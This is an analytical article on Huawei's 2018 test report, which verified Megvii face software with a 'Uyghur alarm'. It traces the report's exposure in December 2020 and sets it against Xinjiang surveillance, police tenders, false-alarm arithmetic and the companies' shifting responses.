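# The Huawei–Megvii "Uyghur alarm" test report and its exposure in December 2020

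## Ethnicity recognition in Chinese policing before the exposure

The Huawei–Megvii test report is a confidential document by the Chinese technology company Huawei, dated 8 January 2018. Huawei recorded in it that face recognition software from another Chinese company, Megvii, worked on Huawei's video equipment, and that a "Uyghur alarm" function, which goes off when software labels a face as Uyghur, had passed. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim Turkic people who live mainly in Xinjiang, in north-western China. IPVM, a US research and trade publication on video surveillance, found the document on Huawei's European website and published it on 8 December 2020, alongside reporting by The Washington Post.

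Huawei is a multinational that makes telecommunications equipment and sells systems for handling surveillance video. Megvii, which is backed by the e-commerce group Alibaba, is one of China's largest face recognition companies. Its software has uses ranging from "smile to pay" phone payments to identifying people for the police, according to ABS-CBN's *China's blacklisted AI firms*. By the time of the test, Chinese police had begun asking suppliers for software that could pick out Uyghurs, and much of the evidence for that demand was public before the Huawei document was exposed.

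### The campaign in Xinjiang

Xinjiang covers a sixth of China's territory and has about 26 million people. Uyghurs made up over 75% of the population in 1953 and make up about 45% today, while the share of Han Chinese, the country's majority, has risen from 7% to about 42%. These figures and the following history come from the UN human rights office's assessment of the region (OHCHR, 2022). Riots broke out in the regional capital, Urumqi, in July 2009, and attacks in cities elsewhere in China killed scores of people in the years around 2009. In May 2014 the government announced the present "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism, which it linked to religious extremism and separatism.

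Repression rose sharply after August 2016, when Chen Quanguo, until then the Communist Party's chief in Tibet, took over in Xinjiang. The authorities then detained an estimated one million Uyghurs in "political education" camps, according to Human Rights Watch's *China Decade of Impunity for Crimes Against Uyghurs* (2026). OHCHR concluded that large-scale arbitrary detention had taken place at least between 2017 and 2019, and that it "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". The office drew on Chinese laws and official statistics, leaked police files it judged likely to be authentic, and 40 interviews.

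China's State Council Information Office, by contrast, described the camps as vocational centres in *Vocational Education and Training in Xinjiang* (2019). It counted several thousand acts of terrorism by separatists and extremists in Xinjiang between 1990 and the end of 2016. It wrote that the centres teach Chinese, law and job skills to people whom extremists have influenced but who have mostly done no serious harm, and do not restrict personal freedom. The government also dismissed the UN assessment. As of August 2026, Human Rights Watch reports that some camps appear to have closed, that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims remain in prison, and that mass surveillance continues.

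That surveillance is the part of the campaign relevant to the Huawei test. OHCHR collected descriptions of cameras with face recognition, iris scans, checkpoints, a dense network of small police stations, and police access to phones and financial records. A police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform gathers data about individuals and flags some of them for possible detention. Private technology companies reportedly supplied much of the equipment. There are also reports that police at roadblocks and airports routinely stopped members of ethnic minorities and let other travellers through "green channels". With the right software, a camera can sort everyone who walks past in this way, while an officer at a roadblock has to do it one person at a time.

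### Matching a face and estimating an attribute

Face recognition, in the strict sense, matches a face in an image to a known person. The software finds the face, turns it into a list of numbers describing it, and compares that list with lists made from stored photographs, for example of wanted people. If two lists are close enough, the software reports a match. It can identify only people whose photographs are already in the database.

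Face attribute analysis estimates a trait such as age, sex or ethnicity from a person's face, without needing a stored photograph of that person. Developers train the software on many faces that people have labelled by hand. It then assigns one of those labels to each new face, often with a confidence score. Ethnicity recognition is face attribute analysis that assigns ethnic labels. IPVM calls the form used to look for Uyghurs "Uyghur analytics".

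Suppliers often sell face recognition and ethnicity recognition together, but Healy (2021), in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, argues that a company with good face recognition still has to develop ethnicity detection separately. Conor Healy, IPVM's government director, wrote the paper as an expert report for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London. He says the development requires thousands of labelled Uyghur faces and, he estimates, thousands of hours of work. If he is right, a product has a "Uyghur" label because somebody decided to build it.

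Ethnicity recognition lets police search for people without first having a suspect. An officer can search for every Uyghur who passed a station entrance last week, including people with no record and no connection to any case, whereas face recognition alone requires the officer to put a person on a watch list before the system can find them. Hong Kong Free Press, summarising a New York Times investigation, described software that sorts people by whether they look Uyghur, marks those who do, and makes the marked records searchable. Police can then run face recognition on the marked faces to identify them.

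### Standards and tenders

IPVM traced part of the demand for ethnicity recognition to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. A 2017 draft ministry standard on face recognition in surveillance systems listed "ethnicity recognition" among the attributes that software should detect, with "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" as the permitted answers. IPVM, which described the draft in November 2019, noted that the required accuracy was only 70%.

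An accuracy requirement of 70% is very low for software that searches a crowd. Suppose that cameras in an eastern city film 100,000 people, of whom 100 are Uyghurs, and that "70% accuracy" means the software labels seven in ten members of each group correctly. It will flag 70 Uyghurs and 29,970 other people, so only about one alert in 430 will be right. A far larger share of alerts would be right in a town where most people are Uyghurs. Even in the eastern city, the software would flag a Uyghur passer-by more than twice as often as anyone else, and an officer who acted on the alerts would stop Uyghurs at a correspondingly higher rate. IPVM expected real systems to have serious accuracy problems. In its experience of testing video software, even estimates of sex are often wrong, and the facial differences that a Uyghur detector would rely on are subtle and unreliable.

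The draft may never have taken effect. IPVM could not find a final version in 2019, which it called a common problem with Chinese government records, and Healy later wrote that the ministry never published one. In 2017 the ministry did issue a related police standard, GA/T 1400.3-2017, which calls for surveillance systems to record "personal attributes" including ethnicity and skin colour but names no ethnic group. Biometric Update's *China's controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu* reported that IPVM had identified the camera makers Uniview, Dahua and Hikvision among the standard's co-authors, and that Dahua denied involvement.

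The ethnicity field in GA/T 1400.3-2017 is officially "recommended", but Healy quotes a supplier of Chinese standards who advises customers to treat that word as "mandatory". Healy also reads "ethnicity" in such standards as shorthand for "Uyghur". The text of the standard alone would not support that reading, which depends on the wording of the unpublished draft and on what police forces and other public bodies wrote when buying equipment.

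Their tenders are much more explicit. In November 2019 IPVM listed 12 government projects that required Uyghur analytics, dated from January 2018 to October 2019. None of the 12 was in Xinjiang. In January 2018, the month of the Huawei test, the Gansu Provincial Public Security Department sought software and hardware for processing police video. Healy quotes its requirement that the system automatically label captured faces by age, gender and "ethnicity (Han and Uyghur)". The police of Chaoyang District in Beijing followed in December 2018 with a project to build and connect public security cameras. In September 2019 the Yulin Intermediate People's Court, in Guangxi in the far south, sought a face analysis system that could tell Uyghurs from Han.

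IPVM thought it almost certain that more such projects existed, because Chinese agencies leave only some tender documents online, and only for a time. The tenders for the 12 projects record what the buyers wanted, but suppliers may have delivered something worse or left a feature switched off. IPVM also could not tell from these documents which companies provided the software.

### What reporters found in 2019

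For an April 2019 article in The New York Times, Paul Mozur spoke to five people with direct knowledge of the systems and reviewed police databases, procurement documents and advertising material. The China Project's *'Automated racism'* lists Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime, CloudWalk and Hikvision as the companies that his article connected with the technology. Megvii was therefore publicly linked to Uyghur recognition almost 20 months before the Huawei document appeared.

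Mozur also had evidence that the technology was in use, which tenders alone cannot establish. In one month of early 2019, a system run by authorities in Sanmenxia, a city on the Yellow River in central China, checked 500,000 times whether residents were Uyghurs. We cannot infer from this count how many different people the cameras filmed, how many of them the software labelled as Uyghur, or what the police did about it. Police were also using the technology in the wealthy eastern cities of Hangzhou and Wenzhou and across the coastal province of Fujian.

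Citing the same article, The China Project reports that almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such technology since the start of 2018. Police in Shaanxi province wanted a camera system that could identify "Uyghur/non-Uyghur attributes". This wording nearly matches the ministry's 2017 draft, which suggests that the draft, or something close to it, was circulating among buyers, although nobody has found a final version. Experts told the newspaper that they knew of no earlier case of a government deliberately using artificial intelligence for racial profiling. Hong Kong Free Press noted that the Ministry of Public Security did not respond to a faxed request for comment.

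In November 2019, Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, was advertising a camera on its Chinese website that could analyse a person's sex, skin colour and ethnicity, "such as Uyghurs, Han", and could detect glasses, masks, caps and beards. The company promised at least 90% accuracy. IPVM found that Google had first indexed the page in April 2019. When IPVM asked about it, Hikvision declined to comment and soon deleted the page.

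The 90% was a sales figure for the whole list of attributes, and spotting glasses is much easier than guessing ethnicity. Even if it held for Uyghurs, the same imagined crowd of 100,000 would produce 90 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones. The page is better evidence of what Hikvision was willing to sell than of how well the camera worked. At a conference in China in 2018, the company had shown software that labelled people as "ethnic minority" without naming a group, and The New York Times had reported that it began phasing the function out that year. A camera on sale in 2019 with "Uyghurs" in its description is hard to reconcile with that report. IPVM looked for other camera models, from Hikvision or its Chinese competitors, that openly offered Uyghur recognition and found none. It suspected that manufacturers were keeping quiet about the feature, which is plausible, though the search results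 would look the same if few cameras had it.

Maya Wang, then the senior China researcher at Human Rights Watch, told IPVM that the technology went beyond racial profiling because it targeted one group "for the purpose of persecution".

### Megvii on the Entity List

The US government had by then acted against several of the suppliers. On 7 October 2019 the Commerce Department announced it was adding 28 Chinese bodies to its Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Twenty belonged to the police apparatus in Xinjiang, and the other eight were companies, including Megvii, Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime and Yitu. Huawei had been on the list since May. Caixin's *Chinese Companies Protest Inclusion in U.S. Export Blacklist* (2019) attributes Huawei's listing to alleged breaches of US sanctions on Iran.

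The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) took effect on 9 October. Anyone sending Megvii goods or technology covered by US export rules then needed a licence, which the bureau by default would refuse for most items. US officials may list an organisation when specific facts give them "reasonable cause to believe" that it is acting against US foreign policy interests or may do so. The bureau gave the same reason for listing all 28 organisations, that they were implicated in abuses in China's campaign against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. It did not specify what Megvii had done. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was the first use of the list against companies over human rights violations that did not otherwise involve goods under US export control.

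Megvii objected that the US government had targeted it "without any evidence", Caixin reported, and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the American accusations an excuse to interfere in the country's politics. In a fuller statement quoted in *3 of China's Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.'s Latest Blacklist* (Elegant, 2019), Megvii said there were "no grounds" for the listing and blamed a "misunderstanding of our company and our technology". It added that projects in Xinjiang had brought in about 1% of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019. The company had reason to care how this looked to investors, since it had applied in August to sell shares in Hong Kong.

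If the revenue figures are accurate, they rebut a charge about Xinjiang. But they don't show whether Megvii sold Uyghur recognition to police elsewhere in China, where all 12 of IPVM's tenders came from and where The New York Times had found the systems in use.

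## What Huawei and Megvii tested in January 2018

The Huawei test report records a Uyghur-specific function in Megvii's software 21 months before the US government put the company on the Entity List, but it does not record a sale. The document, dated 8 January 2018, is in Chinese, and its title describes it as an "Interoperability Test Report" on Huawei's video cloud and Megvii's "dynamic" face recognition. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) reproduces parts of it, including a marking that translates as "Huawei confidential, prohibited to spread without permission". Huawei representatives signed the report, according to the trade site ID Tech, which was summarising The Washington Post. Their signatures make it hard to dismiss the document as a draft or as Megvii's sales material.

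### The purpose of the test

An interoperability test checks whether one company's software works on another company's equipment. Common failures in video surveillance include software that cannot read a camera's video and alerts that never appear on the operator's screen. Testers go through a list of functions and record whether each one worked, but they may not measure how often the software is right.

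Huawei had a commercial reason to run such tests. In September 2017, four months before the date on the test report, it launched a "video cloud", a system that stores and analyses footage from many cameras on shared servers. Huawei's *Driving the Evolution of Videos to Enable Actionable Intelligence* (2017) presents this as an open platform on which public safety agencies can run analysis software from many companies. The announcement names six partners, including Megvii's competitors Yitu and SenseTime but not Megvii. Customers would buy the platform only if the partners' software ran on it, so each new partner presumably required more testing.

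The announcement also suggests that police were the obvious customers for Huawei's video cloud. A captain in the Shenzhen police's video surveillance unit praised a platform that his force had spent two years developing with the company. Huawei suggested civilian uses as well, such as regulating traffic, watching crowds at scenic spots and finding missing people. The test report does not mention where anyone was using the software.

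### Who supplied what

According to the test report, the two companies "jointly provided a face recognition solution". Huawei supplied the cameras, servers, storage and network equipment, and FusionSphere, its software for running many programs on a shared pool of servers. Megvii supplied the "dynamic" face recognition software, so its part of the system analysed the faces. This fits Huawei's later statement that it provides only general-purpose products for such tests, but Huawei's staff still checked Megvii's functions individually and by name.

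The processors were Tesla P4 cards from the American company NVIDIA. The P4 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many simple calculations at once and so suits the neural networks used in modern face analysis. According to the test report, the card "can effectively boost the acceleration of deep learning algorithms". NVIDIA (2019) advertised the P4 in a data sheet for speech, visual search and video recommendations, and said that one card could analyse up to 35 high-definition video streams in real time.

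The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) explains that ordinary processors can usually handle facial recognition, but that a system may need a GPU to keep up with live video or with many faces in one image. The P4 cards therefore suggest that the companies were testing analysis of live video. They are not evidence for or against testing of ethnicity recognition, because the same card would run any of Megvii's functions.

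NVIDIA knew that Huawei was using its processors for surveillance video. IPVM reports that in a September 2017 blog post, since deleted, NVIDIA wrote that its P4 cards had made Huawei's video management product 22 times faster. IPVM could not determine whether NVIDIA knew about the Uyghur alarm, and noted that the cards were freely available. NVIDIA did not answer CNBC's request for comment, according to a CNBC article carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

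### From a face to an alarm

In the Chinese industry, "dynamic" face recognition generally means recognizing people from live video as they move, rather than from still photographs such as identity pictures. Someone who walks past one of the cameras does not have to stop or look at the lens, and may not know the camera is there.

The software first searches the video for a face. When it finds hers, it cuts the face out, straightens it and shrinks it to a small square. The National Academies give typical sizes from 112 by 112 to 256 by 256 pixels, too coarse to show individual hairs or skin pores. If she was far away or in shadow, the square may contain little useful detail.

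A neural network then turns the square into a list of numbers called a template. Each layer of the network weights and combines the output of the layer before. Developers train the network so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists even when the lighting, angle or expression differs. The next step in face recognition is to compare the template with those of stored photographs, but an alarm based on ethnicity can skip it.

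It needs a label instead. The part of the software that assigns labels, called a classifier, scores each possible answer, such as "Uyghur" or "Han", and picks the one with the highest score. The classifier may rely on things other than the shape of a face. In *Do They All Look the Same?*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks to tell Chinese, Japanese and Korean faces apart. The networks were right 75% of the time, compared with 39% for people and 33% for random guessing. Among the features that differed most between the groups were fringes, smiling and bushy eyebrows. A classifier that uses hairstyles and smiles is partly sorting people by how they present themselves. A Uyghur classifier could similarly learn to rely on beards.

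The system then applies a rule, which in its simplest form is to raise an alarm whenever the label is "Uyghur" and the score is above some threshold. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer Uyghurs but wrongly flags more people who are not Uyghur.

John Honovich, IPVM's president, told CNBC that Megvii's software generates the alarm and sends it to Huawei's system, where "the monitors (e.g., police) can review and respond". Biometric Update's *Huawei accused of using ethnicity-based biometrics to develop alert for Chinese authorities* cites the test report as saying that the system could bring up video from ten seconds before it identified a Uyghur to ten seconds after, so an operator would see where the person had come from and which way they went.

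The test report documents only part of this sequence. It shows that Huawei's cameras and servers were running Megvii's software, that the software could assign an ethnicity and had a Uyghur alarm, and that an operator could retrieve the video around an identification. The detection step, the template, the scores and the threshold come from general knowledge of how such systems work. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes much the same path from detection to template in most face recognition software, so Megvii's probably worked similarly. Honovich's account of how the alarm travels is an expert's explanation, not part of the report. ID Tech also describes an automatic notification to the police. That would happen if the police were running the system or had asked for such a link, but the test report names no operator.

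### Ethnicity recognition and the Uyghur alarm

Huawei recorded the Uyghur alarm and ethnicity recognition as two entries in separate tables, though many accounts of the document treat them as one function. The alarm appears in a table of dozens of "basic functions of Megvii's facial recognition system" that Huawei "verified". Ethnicity is listed as an output in the table for "face attribute analysis". The software could also sort people by age and sex. Huawei marked both the alarm and the ethnicity output "passed".

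Massimo Introvigne, a sociologist writing about the document in the magazine Bitter Winter, placed "recognition based on ethnicity" among the basic functions and said that this was what "Uyghur alarm" meant. IPVM had written that the ethnicity result was "in a separate box", meaning a box on the page. The BBC's article *Huawei* described this as a separate box "added to Megvii's software", as though it were an extra device.

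Attribute analysis is a common product. Face++'s *Face Attributes*, a page from Megvii's public platform for software developers, offers estimates of age, gender, smile intensity, emotion, "beauty" and gaze direction, among other things. It does not list ethnicity, so the software that Huawei tested could do something that Megvii did not advertise there. Unlike an ethnicity label, which could be one more attribute stored until someone searches for it, an alarm interrupts an operator and calls for a response, so whoever designed this one treated the presence of a Uyghur as an event worth reporting.

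The alarm most likely used the ethnicity output as its trigger. The two separate entries do not prove this, because a "Uyghur alarm" could instead match faces against a watch list of particular Uyghurs. Biometric Update describes retrieving video from before and after the system "automatically identified" a Uyghur. That detail fits an ethnicity trigger better, but does not quite rule out a watch list. Biometric Update also reports that language recognition was one of the features. It is unclear what that involved, and a system that works from faces has no obvious need for it.

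### What a pass means

The word "passed" next to the Uyghur alarm shows that the function existed in January 2018 and ran on Huawei's equipment. It also shows that the alarm was on the list of things to check, so the testers cannot have come across it by accident. Healy similarly says the test verified that Megvii's functions "could operate with Huawei technology".

The passing result does not show how well the alarm worked. A tester could reasonably have marked it as passed after playing one video of one Uyghur face and seeing one alert. Even in a long trial, the test videos might not have resembled a real street. The result also does not show whether anyone bought the software, whether a buyer switched the alarm on, or whether police ever acted on it.

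A high score for ordinary face recognition would not show how well the system detected ethnicity. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has evaluated identification and face analysis in separate programmes since 2023.

Researchers have reported very high accuracy for ethnicity recognition, usually on fairly clear pictures. *DeepEthnic* (2019), a paper on classifying ethnicity from photographs, describes an earlier academic classifier that sorted faces into Han, Uyghur and non-Chinese with an average success rate of 99%. The best face recognition software of 2023 could search police photographs of 12 million people and find the right person 99.9% of the time, according to the National Academies, but accuracy "falls off sharply" when the subject is not cooperating and the photographer is not following a standard. Honovich told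 CNBC that the bad angles, poor light and long distances of real surveillance would make ethnicity recognition less accurate too.

### How many alarms would be wrong

The table below extends the example of 100,000 passers-by to software that is right 99% of the time and to a place with many Uyghurs. The figures are illustrative, not results of Huawei's test, for which no accuracy figure is known. They again assume that the software is right equally often for Uyghurs and for everyone else, and that each person walks past once. The police ministry's 2017 draft standard required 70% accuracy, Hikvision advertised 90%, and the academic result was 99%.

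| Uyghurs among 100,000 passers-by | Software is right | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 70 | 29,970 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 45,000 | 70% | 31,500 | 16,500 | 66% |
| 45,000 | 90% | 40,500 | 5,500 | 88% |
| 45,000 | 99% | 44,550 | 550 | 99% |

If *p* is the share of passers-by who are Uyghur and *a* is the software's accuracy, the share of alarms that are correct is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)). In a city with few Uyghurs, most alarms would be false. If 100 of 100,000 passers-by were Uyghur, software that is 99% accurate would be wrong in ten alarms out of 11, because a 1% error rate among the other 99,900 people would produce about 999 false alarms, against 99 correct ones. If 45% of the passers-by were Uyghur, as in Xinjiang's population, software that is 90% accurate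 would be right in nearly nine alarms out of ten, although it would miss 4,500 Uyghurs.

A buyer could reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold. Suppose a stricter setting catches only half of the 100 Uyghurs but wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It would produce 50 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about 5% would be correct, up from 0.9%. An officer who responded to every alarm would still mostly stop people who were not Uyghur.

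Repeated filming raises the chance of a false alarm. If a system wrongly flags people who are not Uyghur one time in ten, and each camera's error is independent of the others, a non-Uyghur person who passes ten cameras has a 65% chance of setting off at least one alarm. In reality the errors would not be independent, because software that misclassifies a face once will tend to do so again, so the false alarms would fall repeatedly on the same people.

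The alarm could still be useful to police in a city with few Uyghurs. If 100 of 100,000 passers-by were Uyghur, an alarm with 90% accuracy would flag about 10,000 people, including 90 of the Uyghurs. Officers could then check those records by eye or with face recognition. A high rate of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that nobody would have wanted the function.

### The Marketplace listing

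IPVM found a Megvii face recognition product on Huawei's online Marketplace for products that run on its systems. According to the listing, the two companies had "jointly conducted interoperability functional verification" and completed the test. The listing alone does not prove that the software with the Uyghur alarm went on sale.

The listing is not enough to show that the tested software went on sale with the alarm. IPVM found no further information in it to compare with the test report, such as a version number or a list of functions, so the listing may refer to a different test or product. Even if the software was the same, Megvii could have removed the alarm or left it out of the version for general sale.

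Huawei's website listing for Megvii shows that the companies' joint testing was part of an ordinary business relationship. Huawei named Megvii as a certified "Huawei Enterprise Partner" and said that customers used Megvii's software to "prevent crime and create a harmonious social atmosphere". ID Tech reports that the two companies announced three surveillance systems for sale after the 2018 test. It is unclear how any of them relates to the system Huawei tested.

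## The exposure and the companies' answers, December 2020

IPVM found the test report through Google on Huawei's European website, where anyone could read it even though Huawei had marked it confidential. For most of its history, IPVM had written for people who work with surveillance cameras. More recently, according to The Atlantic's *The Tech Site That Took On China's Surveillance State* (2023), it had produced a string of scoops about Chinese surveillance companies, many with large newspapers. It shared the test report with The Washington Post.

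IPVM and the Post both asked Huawei about the document, and Huawei took it down. IPVM writes that Huawei deleted the file shortly after IPVM asked for comment, while the BBC writes that the page became inaccessible shortly after the Post asked. Both accounts may be right, since IPVM and the Post were working together and could have written to Huawei at about the same time. Huawei removed the file once it knew that journalists had it, but a company might do the same with any confidential paper that turned up on its public website, so the removal is weak evidence that Huawei thought it had done something wrong. The file's original location is more useful, because it largely settles where the document came from.

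IPVM and the Post published their reports on Tuesday 8 December 2020. The Standard, carrying CNBC's coverage in *Huawei and Megvii tested software to alert police to Uighurs report says*, reported that neither Huawei nor Megvii denied the document was genuine. Huawei's spokespeople in effect confirmed it by describing the test and later discussing who had approved the document.

### The first answers

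Huawei replied on 8 December that this was "simply a test" that "has not seen real-world application". It said it supplied only "general-purpose products for this kind of testing", not "custom algorithms or applications", and that it obeyed the law wherever it operated.

The point about general-purpose products fits the equipment Huawei supplied, but not its check of a function named after one ethnic group. The claim about real-world use is harder to assess. The test report mentions no deployment, so it does not contradict Huawei. If Huawei meant only that the installation it tested never left the laboratory, it was well placed to know. It may have meant that no customer had ever run Megvii's Uyghur alarm on Huawei equipment, which would be much harder to establish, because Huawei sold its video cloud as an open platform for other companies' software. A supplier of equipment alone may not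 know which functions its customers switch on. IPVM asked Huawei how it could be certain that nobody had used the system, and has published no answer. Huawei declined to answer CNBC's further questions.

Huawei's assurance that it obeyed the law does little to show whether it sold the software to police. IPVM pointed out that such software is legal in China, so Huawei could have sold it to police across the country and still made the same statement.

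Megvii replied the same day that its products are "not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups". It said its business was about people's safety and well-being, not monitoring any demographic group. It would not discuss the document on the record.

Megvii's denial is hard to reconcile with the test report, according to which its software could assign an ethnicity to a face and had an alert for Uyghurs. Assigning an ethnicity is labelling, however the label is used. Megvii might have meant that it had not designed its products mainly for that purpose, and that the alarm was one option among dozens. Or it might have removed the functions after January 2018, in which case its statement was true when it was made. But Megvii did not say so, although that would have been a much better defence than a general denial.

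In the prospectus for its attempted share sale, Megvii had named Emmanuel Lagarrigue, the chief innovation officer of Schneider Electric, as a member of its "AI Ethics Committee", but Lagarrigue told IPVM that he had never joined. Megvii had approached him in mid-2019, and he declined later that year, before the committee had been assembled. Megvii may have expected him to accept. The committee did not yet exist at the time of the 2018 test, so it cannot have reviewed the Uyghur alarm beforehand.

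### "Purely slander"

In a fax to CNBC that news outlets were quoting by 10 December, China's foreign ministry called IPVM's report "purely slander". It argued that using modern technology and big data for "social management" was common practice around the world, and that China "doesn't go any further than countries in America and Europe". It said that face recognition in some public places helped prevent crime, had the support of people of all ethnic groups, and was "not targeting any particular ethnic groups".

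The comparison has some basis if it is about face recognition in general. Sonnemaker (2020), in *Huawei reportedly worked with 4 additional companies to build surveillance tools*, pointed out that American police forces, and even schools, had come to rely on it more despite growing evidence of racial and gender bias. However, a system that makes more mistakes with some groups is different from one with an alarm for members of a particular group. The ministry gave no example of an American or European police force using such an alarm. Nor did it explain how a function called "Uyghur alarm" could avoid targeting an ethnic group. As for the claim of slander, Huawei had already acknowledged the test.

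### Griezmann and the subcontractor

On Thursday 10 December, Antoine Griezmann, a forward for Barcelona and the French national team, told his more than 30 million Instagram followers that he was immediately ending his partnership with Huawei. He had been a brand ambassador for the company since 2017. He cited "strong suspicions" that Huawei had helped develop a Uyghur alert, and asked the company to go beyond denying the accusations and condemn "this mass repression".

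Griezmann's wording goes slightly beyond the document, which shows Huawei testing a function in Megvii's software, not writing it. But he spoke only of suspicions, and Huawei did contribute in a sense by getting the alarm to run on its equipment.

Huawei was a leading seller of smartphones in Europe, so losing a famous footballer hurt it in an important market. Griezmann was also taking a risk. The Business Standard's *Griezmann ends commercial relationship with Huawei* describes what happened a year earlier when Mesut Özil, then at Arsenal, criticised China's treatment of the Uyghurs. Chinese state television dropped an Arsenal match from its schedule, and Özil disappeared from a football video game in China. Barcelona declined to comment on Griezmann's decision. His teammate there, Lionel Messi, had become a Huawei ambassador that year.

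Huawei's position changed on the same day. It said that it was "saddened", offered to speak to Griezmann personally, and told the BBC that non-discrimination was "at the heart of our values as a company". Its statement to Sky Sports, in *Antoine Griezmann*, also gave a new account of the document. Huawei said the document's language was "completely unacceptable" but was "not Huawei's language" and described functions provided by Megvii. It said the person who approved the document had been a subcontractor, not an employee, and was "clearly not aligned with our company's values". Huawei called this a mistake from three years earlier and said it had made "substantial progress" since.

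Two days earlier Huawei had treated the test as routine. It was now apologetic, but mostly about the wording and about one man. The wording is a side issue, because the alarm would still go off when it labelled a face as Uyghur, whatever it was called. By blaming Megvii for the wording, Huawei also undermined its partner's denial of 8 December. If the document described functions that Megvii provided, then Megvii had provided a Uyghur alert, and the denial was misleading at best.

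Huawei representatives signed the document, but the explanation about the subcontractor is possible because a contractor can sign on a company's behalf. It doesn't explain who put the alarm on the list of functions to test or who put the finished report on Huawei's website. Huawei did not say whether the same person had done all of this, or whether any employee had read the report in the following three years.

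Huawei ended the statement by thanking the media for "drawing this matter to our attention". This may have been only politeness, but if Huawei's managers did learn of the test from journalists, they would have had little time to check whether anyone had used the alarm before the company said nobody had.

Huawei's French branch said in a separate statement, translated by IPVM, that Huawei does not develop face recognition algorithms or apps, or "solutions targeting ethnic groups". It also said that Huawei does not help develop the "application layers" that determine how customers use its technology. An application layer is the software that does a particular job on general equipment, and Megvii did supply it in the 2018 test. But Huawei was closer to the technology's use than the statement implied. IPVM cited research by ASPI, an Australian think tank, which found that Huawei "works directly"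 with the police in Xinjiang on a range of projects.

### Four more companies

On 12 December the Post reported in a second article that Huawei had worked with dozens of security companies on surveillance products. According to Sonnemaker's summary of the article in Business Insider, products made with four of these companies came with claims that they could estimate, track or visualise people's ethnicity. The four were Beijing Xintiandi Information Technology, DeepGlint, Bresee and Maiyuesoft.

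The evidence again came from Huawei's own website, which had details of more than 2,000 joint products. After the Post contacted Huawei, the company took the site offline temporarily, then restored it with only 38 products. Outsiders could no longer look through the full listings for similar products, though a company that had just learned of unacceptable material among its partners' listings might well remove them all while it checked.

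The second article made it much harder to believe that the Megvii test was one subcontractor's lapse. IPVM's Honovich told the Post, "This is not one isolated company. This is systematic." Still, marketing claims are weaker evidence than a signed test report, since a company can advertise a function that barely works, and a product that tracks ethnicity does not necessarily have an alarm for Uyghurs.

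Biometric Update's *Huawei allegedly partnered on more biometric ethnicity-tracking systems* reports that Huawei had provided some of the partners' products to authorities in Xinjiang, a link that the Megvii document does not contain. It adds that, according to documents from Huawei's website, face recognition systems were in use in Urumqi and a camera system covered the region's highways. It is unclear whether any product that reached Xinjiang could recognise ethnicity.

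Other products in Huawei's marketing material were not explicitly linked to ethnicity. One, made with the equipment supplier Vikor, could alert the authorities when a crowd began to form. Another, from the speech technology company iFlytek, compared recordings from phones or apps with a database of tens of millions of voices. Uyghurs have said that officials at checkpoints pulled them aside and made them read a text aloud for a recording, presumably to add their voices to such a database.

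By 14 December Huawei had issued a new statement, saying that it did not "develop or sell systems that identify people by their ethnic group", that it took the Post's allegations "very seriously", and that it was investigating them. In the full text, which IPVM posted on 15 December, Huawei also promised to "further optimize our internal management systems". IPVM asked to hear how the investigation went.

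Huawei's position had changed from having nothing to explain, to blaming a subcontractor, to admitting that there was something to investigate. Yet it issued its denial before the investigation was finished, and worded it narrowly. "Develop or sell" does not cover testing another company's system, certifying that company as a partner or listing its products, all of which Huawei had done with Megvii. The denial could therefore be literally true without explaining the test report.

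Huawei was also inconsistent about its safeguards. It wrote to IPVM that developing ethics and governance for such new technology "must be a conscious, ongoing, and collaborative process", but it told the BBC that it complied with "ethics and governance systems around emerging technology", which sounds as though such systems already existed.

Alibaba, one of Megvii's backers, faced a similar story that week, after a report revealed that its cloud unit had developed a face recognition feature that could help users identify Uyghurs. On 17 December Alibaba said it was "dismayed to learn" of this, as quoted in Hong Kong Free Press' *Alibaba dismayed that Alibaba Cloud developed feature allowing firms to identify Uighur* (2020). Like Huawei, it said the feature was only part of a test and no customer had deployed it. Outsiders could not check that claim any more easily than Huawei's. But Alibaba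 admitted that its own unit had built the feature, and said it had "eliminated any ethnic tag" from its products. In its statements that month, Huawei announced no comparable change to a product.

### A resignation in Denmark

Tommy Zwicky, a former journalist, had run communications for Huawei in Denmark since July. In mid-December Henrik Moltke, a technology reporter at the Danish Broadcasting Corporation, asked him on Twitter how he would explain the reports about the Uyghur alarm. "I can't, therefore I have resigned," Zwicky replied, according to VICE's *Senior Huawei Executive Resigns Over Muslim-Tracking Technology*. He later deleted the tweet but confirmed his resignation on 15 December.

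The next day he told VICE that he had "left because of how the Uighur case was handled". He did not elaborate, but he may have objected more to Huawei's response than to the test itself. His contract ran until February, and he told Sudhaman that he would say more once he had left (*Huawei Comms Heads Step Down In UK & Denmark*, 2020).

Huawei declined to comment to IPVM on the resignation, but it disputed Zwicky's rank. The BBC reports that his boss described him as a low-level public relations manager, and that Huawei objected to the title "vice president of communications" because it denotes a senior role. But articles from the time of his appointment reported that Huawei had created the title for him, and quoted the head of Huawei Denmark praising him as "a well-known and respected name in the Danish media". Zwicky told the BBC that vice president had been his title. Whatever his rank,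 his job was to explain the company to the Danish public, and he said he could not do so on this subject.

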